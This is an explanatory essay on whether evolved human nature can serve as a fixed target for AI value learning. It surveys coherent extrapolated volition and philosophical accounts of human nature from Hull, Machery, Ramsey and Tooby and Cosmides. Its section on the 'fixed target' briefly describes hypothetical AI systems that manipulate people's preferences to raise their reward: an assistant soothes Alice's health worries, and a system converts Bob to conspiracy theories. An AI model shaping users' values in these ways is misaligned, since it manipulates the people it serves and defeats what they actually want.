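# Whether evolved human nature can serve as a fixed target for learning human values

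## The question and the argument to be tested

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system infers from evidence what people value and acts on its current best estimate, instead of starting with a finished list of goals. Designers who tell such a system to serve "human values" must still specify, at least roughly, what the phrase refers to. What people say they want, what they buy and what they would want after thinking it over often differ, so a system that learned one of these well could serve people badly by the standard of another.

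One proposed answer, from biology, is that human values are the preferences most people share because of how their species evolved. Evolved human nature would then be the target of value learning, which is what the learner's estimate has to match. This target is appealing partly because it looks fixed, since a species changes far more slowly than an opinion does. Whether evolved human nature can serve as such a target depends on several claims that are easy to confuse.

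### Learning what to value

The case for having machines learn human values starts from the difficulty of writing those values down. A machine does what its program specifies, which may poorly match what its programmers intended. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a technical paper by Nate Soares, gives this gap as the reason to build systems that learn what to value. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an earlier example in which engineers train an AI to make humans smile, and it acquires a goal that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

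Daniel Dewey gave the alternative a precise form in 2011, in a paper that LessWrong's *Value Learning* quotes. His learner does not start with one utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better). It starts with a pool of them, and attaches to each a probability that depends on everything it has observed so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected value across the pool. Writing $h$ for the history of observations and $U$ for a candidate utility function, the rule is roughly

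$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, a]$$

Suppose a household robot assigns a 70% probability to its owner wanting the papers on her desk cleared away, and a 30% probability to her having laid them out in an order she needs. Clearing them is worth 1 in the first case and −10 in the second, so the expected value of clearing is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. Leaving them alone is worth 0, so the robot does that. Further evidence about the owner would shift the probabilities.

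The formula does not specify what makes one candidate the right one. To raise or lower the probability of some $U$, the learner needs a rule for what counts as evidence about it, and any such rule depends on some definition of values. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argued that no proposal at the time had a satisfactory definition, and that the economist's notion of preference, which infers what people want from what they choose, was inadequate. In one of the paper's examples, a child points at one of two trays of treats, knowing that she will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray anyway. A learner that took choices at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

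Language models, the most widely used AI systems today, are not value learners in Dewey's strict sense. Developers first train a base model to predict text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. They then train it into an assistant using people's judgements of which answers are better, another model's grades of the answers against written principles, or both. Information about human values enters at both stages, so the question of which values an AI should learn applies to these systems too.

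### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known answer is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would follow what humankind would converge on wanting if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and giving him box A would not help him. "Extrapolating" his volition means working out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The other conditions extend this to cases where he lacks time, self-knowledge or company.

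"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. Yudkowsky did not mean a majority vote, since a muddled, minor preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI is meant to leave the options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives an example. Nearly everyone, however well informed, might want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings to them.

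Yudkowsky deliberately left open what else humankind would turn out to want. He thought that any list of principles written by programmers would contain errors and, worse, gaps. He pictured human psychology as a sum of hundreds of components, $U_1(x)$, $U_2(x)$ and so on, though he granted that people don't really run on utility functions. Ten commandments would at best give the AI rough copies of the first ten components, and it would disregard the rest entirely. He also didn't think programmers deserved a larger vote than anyone else. So he offered CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for asking what people want, which might include replacing CEV with something else. He wrote of his own moral views, "I cannot tell you specifically the right answer."

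Agreeing on a procedure before anyone knows its output has some merit. In Arbital's analogy, two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to settle it by experiment. The drawback is that nobody can inspect the answer in advance, or even be sure that there is one. Extrapolation might fail to converge, or might converge on different results depending on where it starts. Arbital calls CEV far too challenging for a project's first attempt at machine intelligence. This looseness led Dearnaley, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, to propose evolved preferences as the definition instead.

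### Selection, fitness and wanting

That proposal uses a few terms from evolutionary theory. Individuals in a population differ, and offspring inherit some of the differences. Natural selection is the process by which inherited differences that help individuals leave more descendants become more common over generations. Fitness measures this reproductive success. Biologists often use a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts a trait's effects on the offspring of relatives.

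An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors leave descendants. Many traits are not adaptations. Blood carries oxygen because that was useful, but its red colour is only a by-product of the colour of haemoglobin. An adaptation reflects the conditions in which selection shaped it, which are called the ancestral environment. In discussing human psychology, writers usually use this term for the life of hunter-gatherers in Africa, long before farming.

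It is tempting to infer that what people "really" want, on an evolutionary view, is fitness. They don't, and Sotala explains why with a model from Singh and colleagues. No organism can observe the effect of an action on its lifetime fitness, so no organism can aim at it directly. What an organism can have is an internal reward function, which makes some events feel good and others bad. Let $r$ be a reward function, $e$ an environment drawn from the range of environments $E$ that the organism may face, $h$ the life that results, and $F(h)$ the fitness of that life. The best reward function, from the point of view of selection, is

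$$r^* = \arg\max_r \mathbb{E}_{e \sim E}\,[F(h_{r,e})]$$

Selection pushes reward functions towards $r^*$, but each creature pursues its own $r$. A hungry man, for example, wants dinner and need not be thinking about grandchildren. The proposal therefore concerns the wants that selection gave people, and an AI that tried to maximise the number of their descendants would have misread it. Because $E$ lies in the past, a reward function that served our ancestors well may not serve people well in a world with supermarkets.

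The model also leaves room for learning. Hunger, pain and the wish for approval are evolved drives, which are inborn sources of reward, aversion and attention. These drives help people acquire attachments, such as a fondness for their grandmother's cooking or loyalty to a political cause. It is not obvious whether "evolved human values" should refer to the drives or to the acquired attachments.

### Two senses of "fixed"

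A navigator trusts a compass because the needle's direction does not depend on where she wants to go. It can still mislead her in two ways. Magnetic north moves over the years, so a bearing taken from an old chart gradually becomes outdated. The iron in her ship also deflects the needle, by an amount that changes with the ship's heading. A newer chart corrects only the first error, because the second comes from the ship she is using the compass to steer.

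A target for value learning can likewise be fixed in two senses: it can stay the same over the relevant time, and it can be unaffected by what the learner does. A target could change over generations in a way that no AI could influence, or it could stay the same until an AI began to influence it.

Ordinary preferences are known to change in both ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and volition among the ways people's preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the target of alignment as "neither fixed nor exogenous", where "exogenous" means set from outside the interaction. On that description, the target is not fixed in either sense. These claims are about preferences in general, and someone who proposes evolved human nature as the target may hope that it is more basic and changes less.

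A formal model by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, makes the distinction exact. In a Markov decision process, the usual model of an AI acting step by step, the system observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a new state and collects a reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which determines how she evaluates what happens, and let it change along with the world:

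$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The target, $\theta$, is fixed in the first sense if it stays constant when the AI does not influence it, and in the second sense if it follows the same path over time whatever the AI does.

Their running example shows how the two can differ. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order a burger. Her preferences have changed, and the assistant has to decide which request to follow. Now suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it found that soothing her worries about health worked better than nagging her. Alice ends up content with her burgers, but this time the assistant helped produce the preference it satisfies.

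### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for evolved human nature as the target needs six premises.

1. Most people share traits that they owe to the evolution of their species.
2. These traits include enough shared values to guide an AI.
3. It is possible to state those values as a target that ranks outcomes as better or worse.
4. The target stays the same, both over time and under the influence of the AI that is learning it.
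5. The target deserves to guide what an AI does.
6. An AI can recover the target from the data available to it.

If all six hold, evolved human nature can serve as a fixed target for learning human values. This argument is a reconstruction of what a defender of the proposal has to believe. Dearnaley's version comes closest, but Dearnaley does not lay it out in these steps.

Premise 1 gives the learner something to learn. "Human nature" here means only whatever most humans have as a result of their species' evolution. If the content of people's values came almost entirely from their upbringing or their own choices, a learner looking for the evolved part would end up describing a particular culture or particular people's decisions.

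The argument needs premise 2 because people can share traits without sharing values. Nearly every child can learn a language, yet people speak thousands of different ones. Similarly, people might share a capacity for acquiring values and still want opposite things, which would be consistent with premise 1.

A list of things that everybody likes would not tell an AI what to do when it can't provide them all. People value both safety and liberty, and Yudkowsky feared, among other outcomes, an AI that protected people from harm by limiting their liberty. To choose, the AI needs a ranking of outcomes, and not every set of preferences yields one. Arbital describes a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Her preferences form a circle, so they alone can't determine which topping is best to bring her. Premise 3 is that shared evolved values don't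 form such a circle, at least for the choices that matter.

The argument needs both halves of premise 4. An AI that learned the target well will slowly become wrong if the target drifts, and it may have a reason to move the target if it can. Carroll and colleagues give a toy example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once the system has made him a believer, he rates it at +100 every time. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at each step quickly recovers its first loss. If it has more than two steps, its best policy is therefore to convert Bob and keep him converted, which would make it match his values very closely because it had produced them.

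So far the argument only describes what people want. Premise 5 has to connect that to what an AI should do about it. Selection might have given humans a universal, neatly ordered and unchangeable taste for revenge, and serving that taste would still be a bad use of a powerful machine. Dale and Saad mention sociopaths and sadists in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* when they discuss whether AIs should align with people's preferences. The same problem can arise with ordinary people. In another of Yudkowsky's stories, Fred wants to kill a man named Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. It would be odd to call killing Steve a way of helping Fred.

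Finally, a target might exist, stay fixed and be worth following, yet the learner might be unable to identify it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a man, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. His behaviour fits both explanations, and the learner can make progress only by using something it already knows, such as that Ben hates anchovies. Premise 6 requires more than knowing what Ben wants. The data come from people whose choices also reflect their upbringing and surroundings, so the learner would have to separate what evolution contributed from all the other influences.

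## Human nature as what most people share through evolution

Premise 1 is that most people share traits that they owe to the evolution of their species, such as walking on two legs. Several prominent biologists and philosophers of biology have attacked a more demanding idea of human nature than premise 1 requires. They held that evolutionary theory leaves no room for human nature at all, and one of them, Michael Ghiselin, called it a superstition. Their attack still matters here, because some of what people hope to get from a "fixed" human nature depends on the idea they refuted.

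### Hull's argument against a human essence

On the essentialist account, human nature is a set of properties that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for being human. The essence of gold, for example, is having 79 protons. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, no other atom is, and the number also explains why gold is yellow. Philosophers and scientists have proposed reason, language, morality, humour and knowledge of death as the equivalent for humans. Such an essence would be convenient for someone building a value learner, because its properties would hold for every person who ever lived or will live.

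The philosopher David Hull argued in a 1986 article, *On Human Nature*, that there is no such essence. He started from the biologists' view that a species is a branch on the tree of descent, which begins when one lineage splits from another and ends when it splits again or dies out. An animal belongs to a species because of its place on the tree, whatever its traits, so a baby born without the capacity for language is still a member of *Homo sapiens*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Nature* contrasts species with nitrogen, which could form tomorrow in a universe that had never contained any. A species can't appear out of nowhere in this way, so a creature exactly like a human being that had evolved on another planet would not be a member of *Homo sapiens*.

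Hull then pointed out that the members of a species vary. Mutation and the reshuffling of parents' genes keep producing differences, which natural selection requires. Some people lack legs, an internal organ or the capacity for speech. So all humans are unlikely to share any given property, and even less likely to share one that no other animal has. Hull granted that a species may occasionally have such a property, but he called such cases "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". As the lineage evolves, later generations could lose the property and still be human, so it can't be what makes them human.

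An essentialist might loosen the definition and count an animal as human if it has enough of the properties on some list. Hull replied that taxonomists had already tried this. If they look only at which properties occur together, they can divide organisms into species in indefinitely many ways.

Giving up the idea of a human essence is only a limited problem for value learning. A developer can still point a learner at people without defining "human", because descent determines who is human. But the developer loses the guarantee that there is something true of all people at all times for the learner to find.

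### Machery's definition

In *A Plea for Human Nature*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2008) accepted Hull's argument but denied that it refuted the idea of human nature. He proposed that human nature consists of the properties "that humans tend to possess as a result of the evolution of their species", which he called the nomological notion. This is the statistical-norm account, because it concerns what most humans are like. It leaves biologists to decide who counts as human.

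A trait is part of human nature in this sense if most humans have it and evolution explains why they do. Examples include walking on two legs, fear at an unexpected noise, and the capacity to speak. The belief that the son of a god died on a cross in Jerusalem doesn't qualify because too few people hold it, about one in six according to Machery. Most people believe that water is wet, but that doesn't qualify either, because they believe it from having touched water and not because of evolution.

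Machery agrees that evolution probably contributes to every common human trait. Even the belief that water is wet depends on an evolved sense of touch. But he counts a trait as part of human nature only if it has an evolutionary history of its own, as a modification of something older. Shame probably has such a history, because it seems to be a modified form of an emotion found in the last common ancestor of humans and the great apes. The belief about water doesn't, however long people have held it, because it isn't a modified form of an older trait.

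On this definition, premise 1 is almost certainly true, because walking on two legs would be enough to satisfy it. The premise by itself is therefore of little use to a value learner. Machery also makes three concessions to defend his definition against Hull, and each affects its use as a target.

He concedes that the traits need not be universal. People with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, may not react fearfully to anything, and a child who never hears language does not learn to speak. An AI that assumed every user had every trait of human nature would therefore be wrong about some users. In a population of eight billion, a preference that 97% of people share is missing in 240 million.

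He also concedes that human nature may change. *Human Nature* reports one of his later examples, that dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when human skin colour became varied. His definition therefore does not make human nature a fixed target. Whether the relevant traits change slowly enough for an AI to rely on them is a separate, factual question.

Finally, Machery denies that human nature is normative and says there is nothing wrong with lacking one of its traits. His example of a trait that might be part of human nature is outgroup bias, the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Calling it part of human nature means that it is common because of evolution, not that people should have it. Machery disagrees here with the Aristotelian tradition, in which a creature's nature also sets a standard for how it ought to develop.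 Someone who wants an AI to follow human nature in Machery's sense therefore needs a further reason why it should.

### Where evolution ends and learning begins

Critics have attacked both of Machery's tests. In *Reconceptualizing Human Nature* (2012), Machery replies to the philosopher Tim Lewens, who had objected to the requirement that evolution explain the trait. Lewens's objection is that people's knowledge of the rules of football also has a long history of gradual modification, so it is not obvious why it should fall outside human nature. Machery answers that this history is cultural, and that only traits explained by biological evolution count as human nature. He accepts that if biological evolution turns out not to explain people's ability to imitate one another, as he takes the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's work to suggest, then imitation isn't part of human nature either.

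The philosopher Grant Ramsey, in *Trait bin and trait cluster accounts of human nature*, doubts that anyone can sort traits into an evolved bin and a learned one. A pupil might, for example, be ashamed that she failed to make the school honour roll. Her feeling has an evolutionary history if we describe it as shame, but presumably not if we describe it as shame about school results, since no line of ancestors left more children by feeling that. Whether her feeling belongs to human nature then depends on how specifically we describe it.

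Machery later answers by asking why one trait is common rather than another. If most people had learned the song "Gangnam Style" and not "Call Me Maybe", the evolution of the larynx could not explain why, since singing either song takes a larynx, and only social learning could. Ramsey replies that one song may have excited people's evolved capacity for pleasure more than the other.

Machery's test seems good enough for clear cases such as two-leggedness or a pop song, but values are seldom that clear. For example, a mother may want her daughter to marry well. Her concern for her child surely has an evolutionary history, but she learned what counts as a good match from the people around her. A learner that kept only the evolved part would capture her wish for something good for her daughter, but very little about what that is.

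Traits that come in degrees raise another problem. Ramsey uses the example of height. Dutch men have become almost 13% taller since the mid-nineteenth century, partly because of diet. Everyone has a height, but no particular height counts as the human height. Preferences also vary in strength, so people may share a preference without holding it equally strongly.

### One design with many settings

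The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby defend a much more uniform human nature. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) distinguishes a person's innate psychology from her manifest psychology, which is what she actually thinks, feels and does. They define human nature as the inborn mental mechanisms and programmes of development that everyone shares. People in different circumstances can turn out very differently because the same mechanisms have worked on different inputs.

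Their main reason for expecting the mechanisms to be uniform comes from sexual reproduction. A complex adaptation has many interdependent parts, and building it takes many genes, but each child gets a random mixture of its parents' genes. A simplified calculation gives an idea of the problem. Suppose that some mechanism needs particular versions of ten genes, and that each person has one copy of each gene. If half the population carries each version, independently of the others, then the chance that a child has all ten is

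$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

If a mechanism requires particular versions of ten genes, and 99% of the population carries each version, a person has about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of inheriting all ten. A mechanism with many parts is therefore reliable only where nearly everybody has the genes for it. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that selection tends to make complex adaptations the same throughout a species. Their example is the stomach, which differs from person to person in size, shape and acidity but has the same basic design.

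Tooby and Cosmides argue that people can share a human nature despite their large genetic variety, much of which they explain by disease. Parasites adapt to their hosts' most common proteins, so people with rare ones have an advantage. In their analogy, three houses have the same floor plan, but one is made of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the others, yet the choice of material makes little difference to the people inside. Genes can similarly vary the body's materials without changing its layout. This variation may still affect behaviour as a side effect. For example, everyone might have the same mechanism for aggression, but genetic differences might make some people easier to provoke.

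Genetic recombination gives a reason to expect the same psychological mechanisms in everyone, but it allows their settings to vary, as when one person has a shorter temper than another. This makes the argument less useful to a value learner, because how much a person wants something looks more like a setting than a mechanism. Two people with identical machinery for fear could still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety. *Human Nature* adds that the comparison with bodily organs may be uneven in its level of detail. "Two lungs and one stomach" is a coarse description, and the equally coarse claim about the mind is that people perceive, believe, desire and feel. That claim is plausible, but it leaves open what they desire. Evolutionary psychologists usually want to make more specific claims about the content of people's minds, which the comparison with organs does less to support.

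In 2005 the philosopher David Buller urged evolutionary psychologists to abandon the search for a universal human nature, which he thought deeply at odds with an evolutionary view of the species. He had argued earlier that processes other than selection, such as drift (chance changes in how common a gene is), may explain the traits in question. He had also argued that human psychology has probably kept evolving since the Pleistocene, the age of hunter-gatherers that ended about 12,000 years ago. These objections are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that selection settled a single design in the ancestral environment, which an AI could learn once and keep, than for Machery. He counts traits that spread by drift as part of human nature and allows it to change, so neither objection refutes him.

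A shared design can also produce different kinds of individuals without any genetic difference between them. A female ant becomes a worker or a queen depending on her diet, but her evolved design limits what she can become. A conditional adaptation is an evolved mechanism that nearly everyone has and that produces different traits in different environments. Tooby and Cosmides think that if people follow different adaptive strategies, they mostly do so through conditional adaptations. If a strategy required a whole set of genes, the set would break up as soon as its carriers had children with people who lacked it. They allow that a single gene might switch people between strategies that everyone has the mechanisms to carry out.

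### Mechanisms and patterns

Richard Samuels, another philosopher, also identifies human nature with underlying causes, namely the mechanisms that produce typical regularities in how people think and behave. These include the systems for vision and memory, the development of the nervous system, and ways of learning that depend on support from the environment. Machery objects that an account of human nature should describe what people are like, and that mechanisms are only part of this. Knowing the mechanisms would help a value learner predict what people would want in circumstances that nobody has yet observed. But most mechanisms, such as the visual system, are not themselves wants that an AI could satisfy.

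Ramsey, in *Human Nature in a Post-Essentialist World*, defines human nature as a pattern of relations among traits rather than a list of traits. He considers all the lives a person could have led, given her genes and the range of environments now available. Some traits reliably follow others across these lives, as fluent English follows a childhood among English speakers. The whole pattern is her individual nature, and human nature is the corresponding pattern across the possible lives of everyone now living.

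Ramsey measures each link in the pattern with two numbers. Let $A$ be an earlier trait and $C$ a later one. The pervasiveness of $A$ and the robustness of the link are

$$p = P(A), \qquad r = P(C \mid A)$$

Some people lack the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a substance found in many foods. If they eat it, they develop a devastating neurological disease. Here $p$ is tiny and $r$ is very high. For drinking alcohol and getting cancer of the oesophagus, $p$ is high and $r$ is low. Ramsey would say it is part of human nature that people who lack this gene and eat phenylalanine develop the neurological disease, rather than ask whether the disease itself is part of human nature.

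Ramsey's account accommodates variation much better than Machery's does, and it fits what psychologists study, which is usually how one trait depends on another. It is also extremely permissive. Ramsey observes that "every human that has mass will die" has the highest possible $p$ and $r$ but is useless. Scientists can pick out the interesting patterns, but this permissiveness is a serious problem if the account is used as a target. For example, one of Ramsey's patterns is that adults who suffered abuse as children tend to be aggressive towards their own children. An AI should know this but should not try to bring it about. Ramsey does not offer his account as a goal, and he denies that there is an eternal human nature "like a fixed target in Plato's heaven".

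### Sex differences

Machery counts only traits that most humans have, so he leaves out those typical of one sex. Menopause is not part of human nature on his definition, since fewer than half of all humans go through it. If men and women have evolved to look for different things in a partner, neither set of preferences belongs to human nature either.

Machery originally defended this rule on practical grounds. Social scientists already pay great attention to differences between people, so a concept that picks out the similarities is useful. Lewens called this reason weak, and Machery now largely agrees. His better argument is that if human nature includes what is typical of one sex, it would be arbitrary to exclude what is typical of one regional population, and then of one family. The concept would include so much that it would be useless.

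An obvious reply is that men and women live wherever people live, while a regional population does not. Machery answers that this reply is appealing only because we think of human nature as widely shared, in which case we might as well require that most humans have the trait. That answer is too quick, because a trait can occur in every human population without occurring in most individuals, and it is worth knowing both how widespread a trait is across populations and how many individuals have it. Tooby and Cosmides treat the sexes as different "morphs", meaning distinct, internally coordinated designs within one species. They find no good evidence of other human morphs, apart from the stages of life. Ethnic groups don't qualify, because about 85% of human genetic variation lies within groups. So there is a principled reason to count sex differences as part of human nature without also counting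 differences between regions or families.

Machery accommodates sex differences by assigning traits typical of males to the nature of human males, who also have the traits of human nature in general, and he treats females the same way. A value learner could likewise start with what most people want and then add what is typical of a person's sex, but it would no longer have one target. If men and women typically wanted different things from an arrangement they had to share, such as a marriage, human nature in Machery's sense would not favour either side.

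### Three preferences in one town

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of account matters. Suppose an AI is planning a new town, and scientists have established three facts about what the town's future residents want.

- Friends nearby: 97% want to live close to their friends, and biological evolution explains why.
- Working hours: half carry a version of a gene that makes them prefer to start work early, and the other half carry a version that makes them prefer to start late.
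- A full larder: 30% want to keep a large store of food at home. Everyone has an evolved mechanism that can produce this wish after a childhood in which food was scarce. Food was scarce for 32% of the residents, and the mechanism produced the wish in 94% of those cases (0.32 × 0.94 ≈ 0.30).

An essentialist could not count any of these preferences as part of human nature, since some people lack even the wish for friends nearby. The answer differs under the naturalistic accounts.

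| Account | Friends nearby | Working hours | A full larder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machery | The preference belongs | Neither preference belongs, because neither has a majority | The wish does not belong, but the tendency to acquire it after scarcity does |
| Samuels | The mechanism behind the preference belongs | Any shared mechanism for timing sleep belongs, but not its two settings | The mechanism belongs |
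| Tooby and Cosmides | The mechanism belongs, if it is part of the universal design | The shared mechanism belongs, and the genetic difference is probably noise or a by-product | The mechanism belongs, as a conditional adaptation |
| Ramsey | The pattern belongs | Both patterns belong, each linking a version of the gene to a preference | The pattern linking scarcity to the wish belongs, with $p = 0.32$ and $r = 0.94$ |

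Machery's verdict on the larder follows from his view that the capacity to speak is part of human nature, although it develops only in children who hear speech. A tendency that appears only after scarcity should count too. Whether the larder counts as part of human nature thus depends on whether we describe the wish that 30% have or the tendency that everyone has.

An AI that aims only at preferences most residents hold as a result of evolution will put friends close together. But it has no basis for setting working hours, and it may well build small kitchens that suit 70% of the residents and distress the rest. An AI that aims at Ramsey's patterns does better here. It can arrange early and late shifts, and it can find out who went hungry as a child and give them bigger larders. However, it does these things only because its designers have also told it to satisfy the preferences that the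 patterns predict, and Ramsey's account does not include that instruction.

An AI that targets the shared mechanism could either build larders or make sure that the next generation of children has enough to eat. If scarcity affected only 5% of childhoods, the share of residents who wanted a full larder would fall to 0.05 × 0.94, or about 5%, without any change in innate psychology. Most people would approve of feeding the children, but the mechanism is equally consistent with either plan, so the AI would have to get that judgement from somewhere else. The mechanism is also consistent with less benign plans. If the wish for friends nearby also turned out to depend on how people grew up, the AI could raise children who didn't mind living apart instead of housing friends together.

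## The blank-slate and existentialist alternatives

Opponents of premise 1 accept that people walk on two legs because of how the species evolved, but they deny that evolution contributed much to what people value, which is the part of the premise that value learning needs. On the blank-slate view, the content of people's values comes almost wholly from experience and culture. On the existentialist view, no given nature determines what a person values, because people make their values by choosing. If the existentialists are right, some of the values to be learned don't exist until somebody chooses them.

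### What Locke denied

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), argued that nobody is born knowing any moral rule. He also asked readers to suppose the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters", which experience fills with ideas. That image made him the usual source for the blank-slate view, although his own position was more moderate.

Locke's main evidence was what whole societies permit. If the rule "parents, preserve and cherish your children" were innate, he argued, everyone would know it to be a duty, yet Greeks and Romans felt no remorse about leaving unwanted infants to die. He granted that people often break rules they know. A thief who hides from his neighbours, for example, probably knows that they are right to disapprove. But Locke thought it impossible that a whole nation would openly allow something that every member knew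 for certain to be wrong. He added that we can sensibly ask for a reason for any moral rule, even the golden rule, whereas nobody who understands the words asks why a thing can't both be and not be.

Locke explained why some rules have wide support without supposing that anyone is born with them. Robbers who murder travellers still keep their promises to one another, because their gang would break up if they didn't. People everywhere may therefore approve of a rule because every group needs it. A learner that found the same rule in a hundred societies would still have to determine whether it came from evolution or whether the societies had worked it out.

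Locke accepted that people are born with wants. He wrote that nature has given everyone "a desire of happiness and an aversion to misery", and that some things please or repel us from our first sensations. He did not consider these wants moral, and thought that they would overturn all morality if nothing restrained them. He believed that people could prove moral truths by reasoning, much as they prove theorems about triangles, so he was not a relativist. On Locke's account too, then, a value learner would find inborn drives, but it would not find inborn agreement on how to live, because people expect happiness from different things and adopt different rules accordingly.

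Locke's argument works against innate moral knowledge, but less well against evolved preferences, which can be unconscious and can be outweighed. A Roman father who abandoned a baby in a hungry year may have had an evolved attachment to his children and a stronger fear that the older ones would starve.

### Culture as the source of values

In the twentieth century, many social scientists gave culture a larger role than Locke had given experience. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, set out the reasoning for this view in ten steps under the name "standard social science model". They did so to reject it, but their reconstruction shows why it persuaded so many people.

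The blank-slate argument starts from the fact that babies are much the same everywhere. A child whose adoptive parents live on another continent grows up with their language and manners, so genes can't explain why groups of people behave so differently. Shared human nature can't explain the profound differences between adults in these groups either, because something constant can't explain something that varies. Newborns also have almost none of the skills and convictions that the adults around them already have. A child in an English-speaking town learns English without inventing or choosing it. The organised content of a mind therefore seems to come from the society around it.

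If culture forms individuals, something must have formed culture, and the standard answer was earlier culture. The anthropologist Robert Lowie held that culture could be explained only in terms of itself. The sociologist Émile Durkheim called individual natures "merely the indeterminate material" that society moulds, and he applied this even to sexual jealousy and a father's love. On this view, evolution gave everyone little more than a capacity for acquiring culture.

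Tooby and Cosmides accept that genes don't explain the differences between groups, but they deny that this makes inborn mechanisms irrelevant to explaining people's values. Suppose one of two identical thermostats is in a cold house and the other is in a warm house. The first switches the heating on and the second leaves it off. The difference in temperature explains why they behave differently, but nobody could explain what either one does without describing how a thermostat works. Likewise, if everyone has the same inborn mechanisms, differences in experience can explain why people's values differ, but the mechanisms still determine which value follows from which experience.

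The argument from newborns is also weak. A trait can develop late because of inherited biology, learning or both, so we can't infer the cause from its absence at birth. Newborns usually have no teeth, for example, but teeth aren't learned.

### Pinker and the charge of a straw man

The psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the case against the cultural view in *The Blank Slate* (2002). He argued that explaining behaviour by learning still requires some inborn machinery that does the learning. He also disputed that the blank slate was the kinder doctrine. If human minds had no content of their own, a ruler could condition people to enjoy servitude, and no one could object that this frustrated a human need. An AI that controlled people's surroundings could do the same.

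Several scholars replied that Pinker was attacking a view nobody held. The philosopher Neil Levy wrote that not even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner had believed in the blank slate of Pinker's title, and the biologist Patrick Bateson called the target a caricature. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, one of Tooby and Cosmides's main examples, had already dismissed the blank slate as a position "which no one of any seriousness holds". Tooby and Cosmides admit that they simplified and left out many social scientists who never accepted the standard model. They also note that psychologists working within it allowed for hunger, thirst and sexual motivation.

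The critics are right that the mind isn't a blank slate, but this does not refute Geertz. He thought that people are born with tendencies and capacities, and that culture manufactures "our ideas, our values, our acts, even our emotions" out of them. A substantial dispute remains over how much these tendencies and capacities limit what culture can make of them. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) give a testable version of the assumption they oppose, which is that the mind consists mostly of general-purpose learning mechanisms that are "equipotential", meaning that they learn one thing as readily as another.

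Experiments on animals count strongly against that assumption. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while a light flashed and a noise sounded, then made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The sick rats later avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. In 1989 Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys edited videos in which another monkey seemed terrified of either a toy snake or some flowers. The monkeys that saw the snake version came to fear snakes, but those that saw the flower version did not come to fear flowers. In the comments on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley suggests that humans are similarly born able to recognise snakes and spiders as categories, and quickly learn from others which species to fear.

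These results show that learning has inborn biases, at least about food and danger, but not that it has comparable biases towards honesty or equality. A defender of the cultural view can accept all of these experiments and still maintain that evolution supplied a few biases and that human values otherwise come from culture.

### Heyes on learned ways of thinking

Heyes, whose work on imitation Machery discussed, has developed the most serious current version of that position. Most people would agree that children learn the rules of their society. Heyes goes further than the older view by arguing that they also learn much of the mental equipment they use to think about rules.

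In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking have a similar origin to reading. A literate adult has brain circuits specialised for print, but genes can't have evolved to build them, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors were illiterate until recently. Children acquire these circuits by being taught to read. On her account, evolution gave people more modest advantages, including greater tolerance of one another, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn and remember.

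Heyes extended this to morality in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023). Suppose a four-year-old scolds another child for pushing into a queue. Heyes proposes that two kinds of process produce this behaviour. One kind, such as learning from reward and punishment, is inborn and exists in many species, but isn't specialised for norms. The other is explicit thought about what people may and may not do, which children develop through conversation and instruction. A rival theory is that the four-year-old has an evolved mechanism for norms, and that her society supplied only the rule about queues.

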